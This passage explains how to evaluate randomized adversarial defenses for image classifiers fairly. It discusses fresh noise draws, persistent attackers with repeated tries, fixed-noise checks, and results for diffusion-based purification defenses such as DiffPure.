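The crossed table would not reveal the mistake. An attack with more attempts would lower the score on the old images, which would look like an attack gap, but it would lower the score on new images by about as much because lucky draws are just as common there. The evaluator needs new noise, and can also run the unaltered images through the model as many times as the attack does, as a control. In the example, each of 80 unaltered images would also have about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten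 runs.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that repeating PGD can usually lower a model's accuracy by a few points, but that with a randomized model, evaluators must be careful about which perturbation they keep. One sensible procedure is to test each candidate on, say, 50 draws of the noise, keep the one that fools the model most often, and score it on new draws.

Zhang and colleagues checked their saved images with a separate program, which also gives Ensemble Everything Everywhere new noise, provided that the program and the attack do not share a random seed. They attacked even the images that the model had misclassified before the attack. AutoAttack normally skips such images, but a randomized model may classify the same image correctly on the next run.

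Using too few draws during the search causes the opposite error. Uesato and colleagues note that an adversarial image built against a few fixed versions of a randomized defense can overfit to those versions and may then fail on a new one, which makes the defense look more robust than it is. They avoided this in their attack on random resizing and padding by drawing a new version at each gradient step. Carlini and colleagues add that even if a defense has enormously many possible random states, an image that fools it on a moderate number of them will often fool it on the rest.

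A single lucky success counts if the attacker can try again. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who may submit the same image to a randomized defense repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If each prediction is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $N$ are correct is $p^N$, or about 12% when $p=0.9$ and $N=20$. One fresh run per image would overstate the defense's robustness to this attacker, so an evaluation should specify how many tries the attacker gets.

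Lucas and colleagues tested this on randomized smoothing. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, but not when the model reused the same noise for every prediction. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also suggests drawing the noise once and keeping it. This makes the model deterministic, so an adversarial image that works once will always work. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the noise to check the attack, because an attack that still fails probably has a bug.

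Fixing the noise can also change what the attacker knows. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports tests of a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. The defense uses random numbers in both stages:

| What the attacker knows about the noise used for scoring | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.27 |
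| The noise added to the image | 45.41 |
| The noise used while cleaning it | 35.25 |
| Both | 16.80 |

These figures come from four attacks, each designed for its own setting, so the 30-point difference between the first and last doesn't measure luck. Rescoring the last attack's images with new noise could give yet another figure. Part of the difference may also be an attack gap, because an attacker who doesn't know the noise has to average gradients over random draws, and the same work found that averaging over more draws lowered accuracy further.

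Researchers disagree about which figure to report. Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to keep its random draws secret, which would favor the first setting, whereas *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that an attacker without access to the noise lacks complete white-box access. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the proper treatment of randomness as still debated.

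Lucas and colleagues also tested fixed noise in DiffPure, another defense that cleans images with a diffusion model. Under Auto-PGD, the original randomized version had 88% accuracy, a version with one fixed noise pattern had 67%, and a version that alternated between two patterns had 83%. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning, not the randomness. But much of the 16-point rise from one pattern to two may occur because the gradient Auto-PGD follows keeps changing, a problem that an attacker who knows both patterns could address by averaging the gradients over them.
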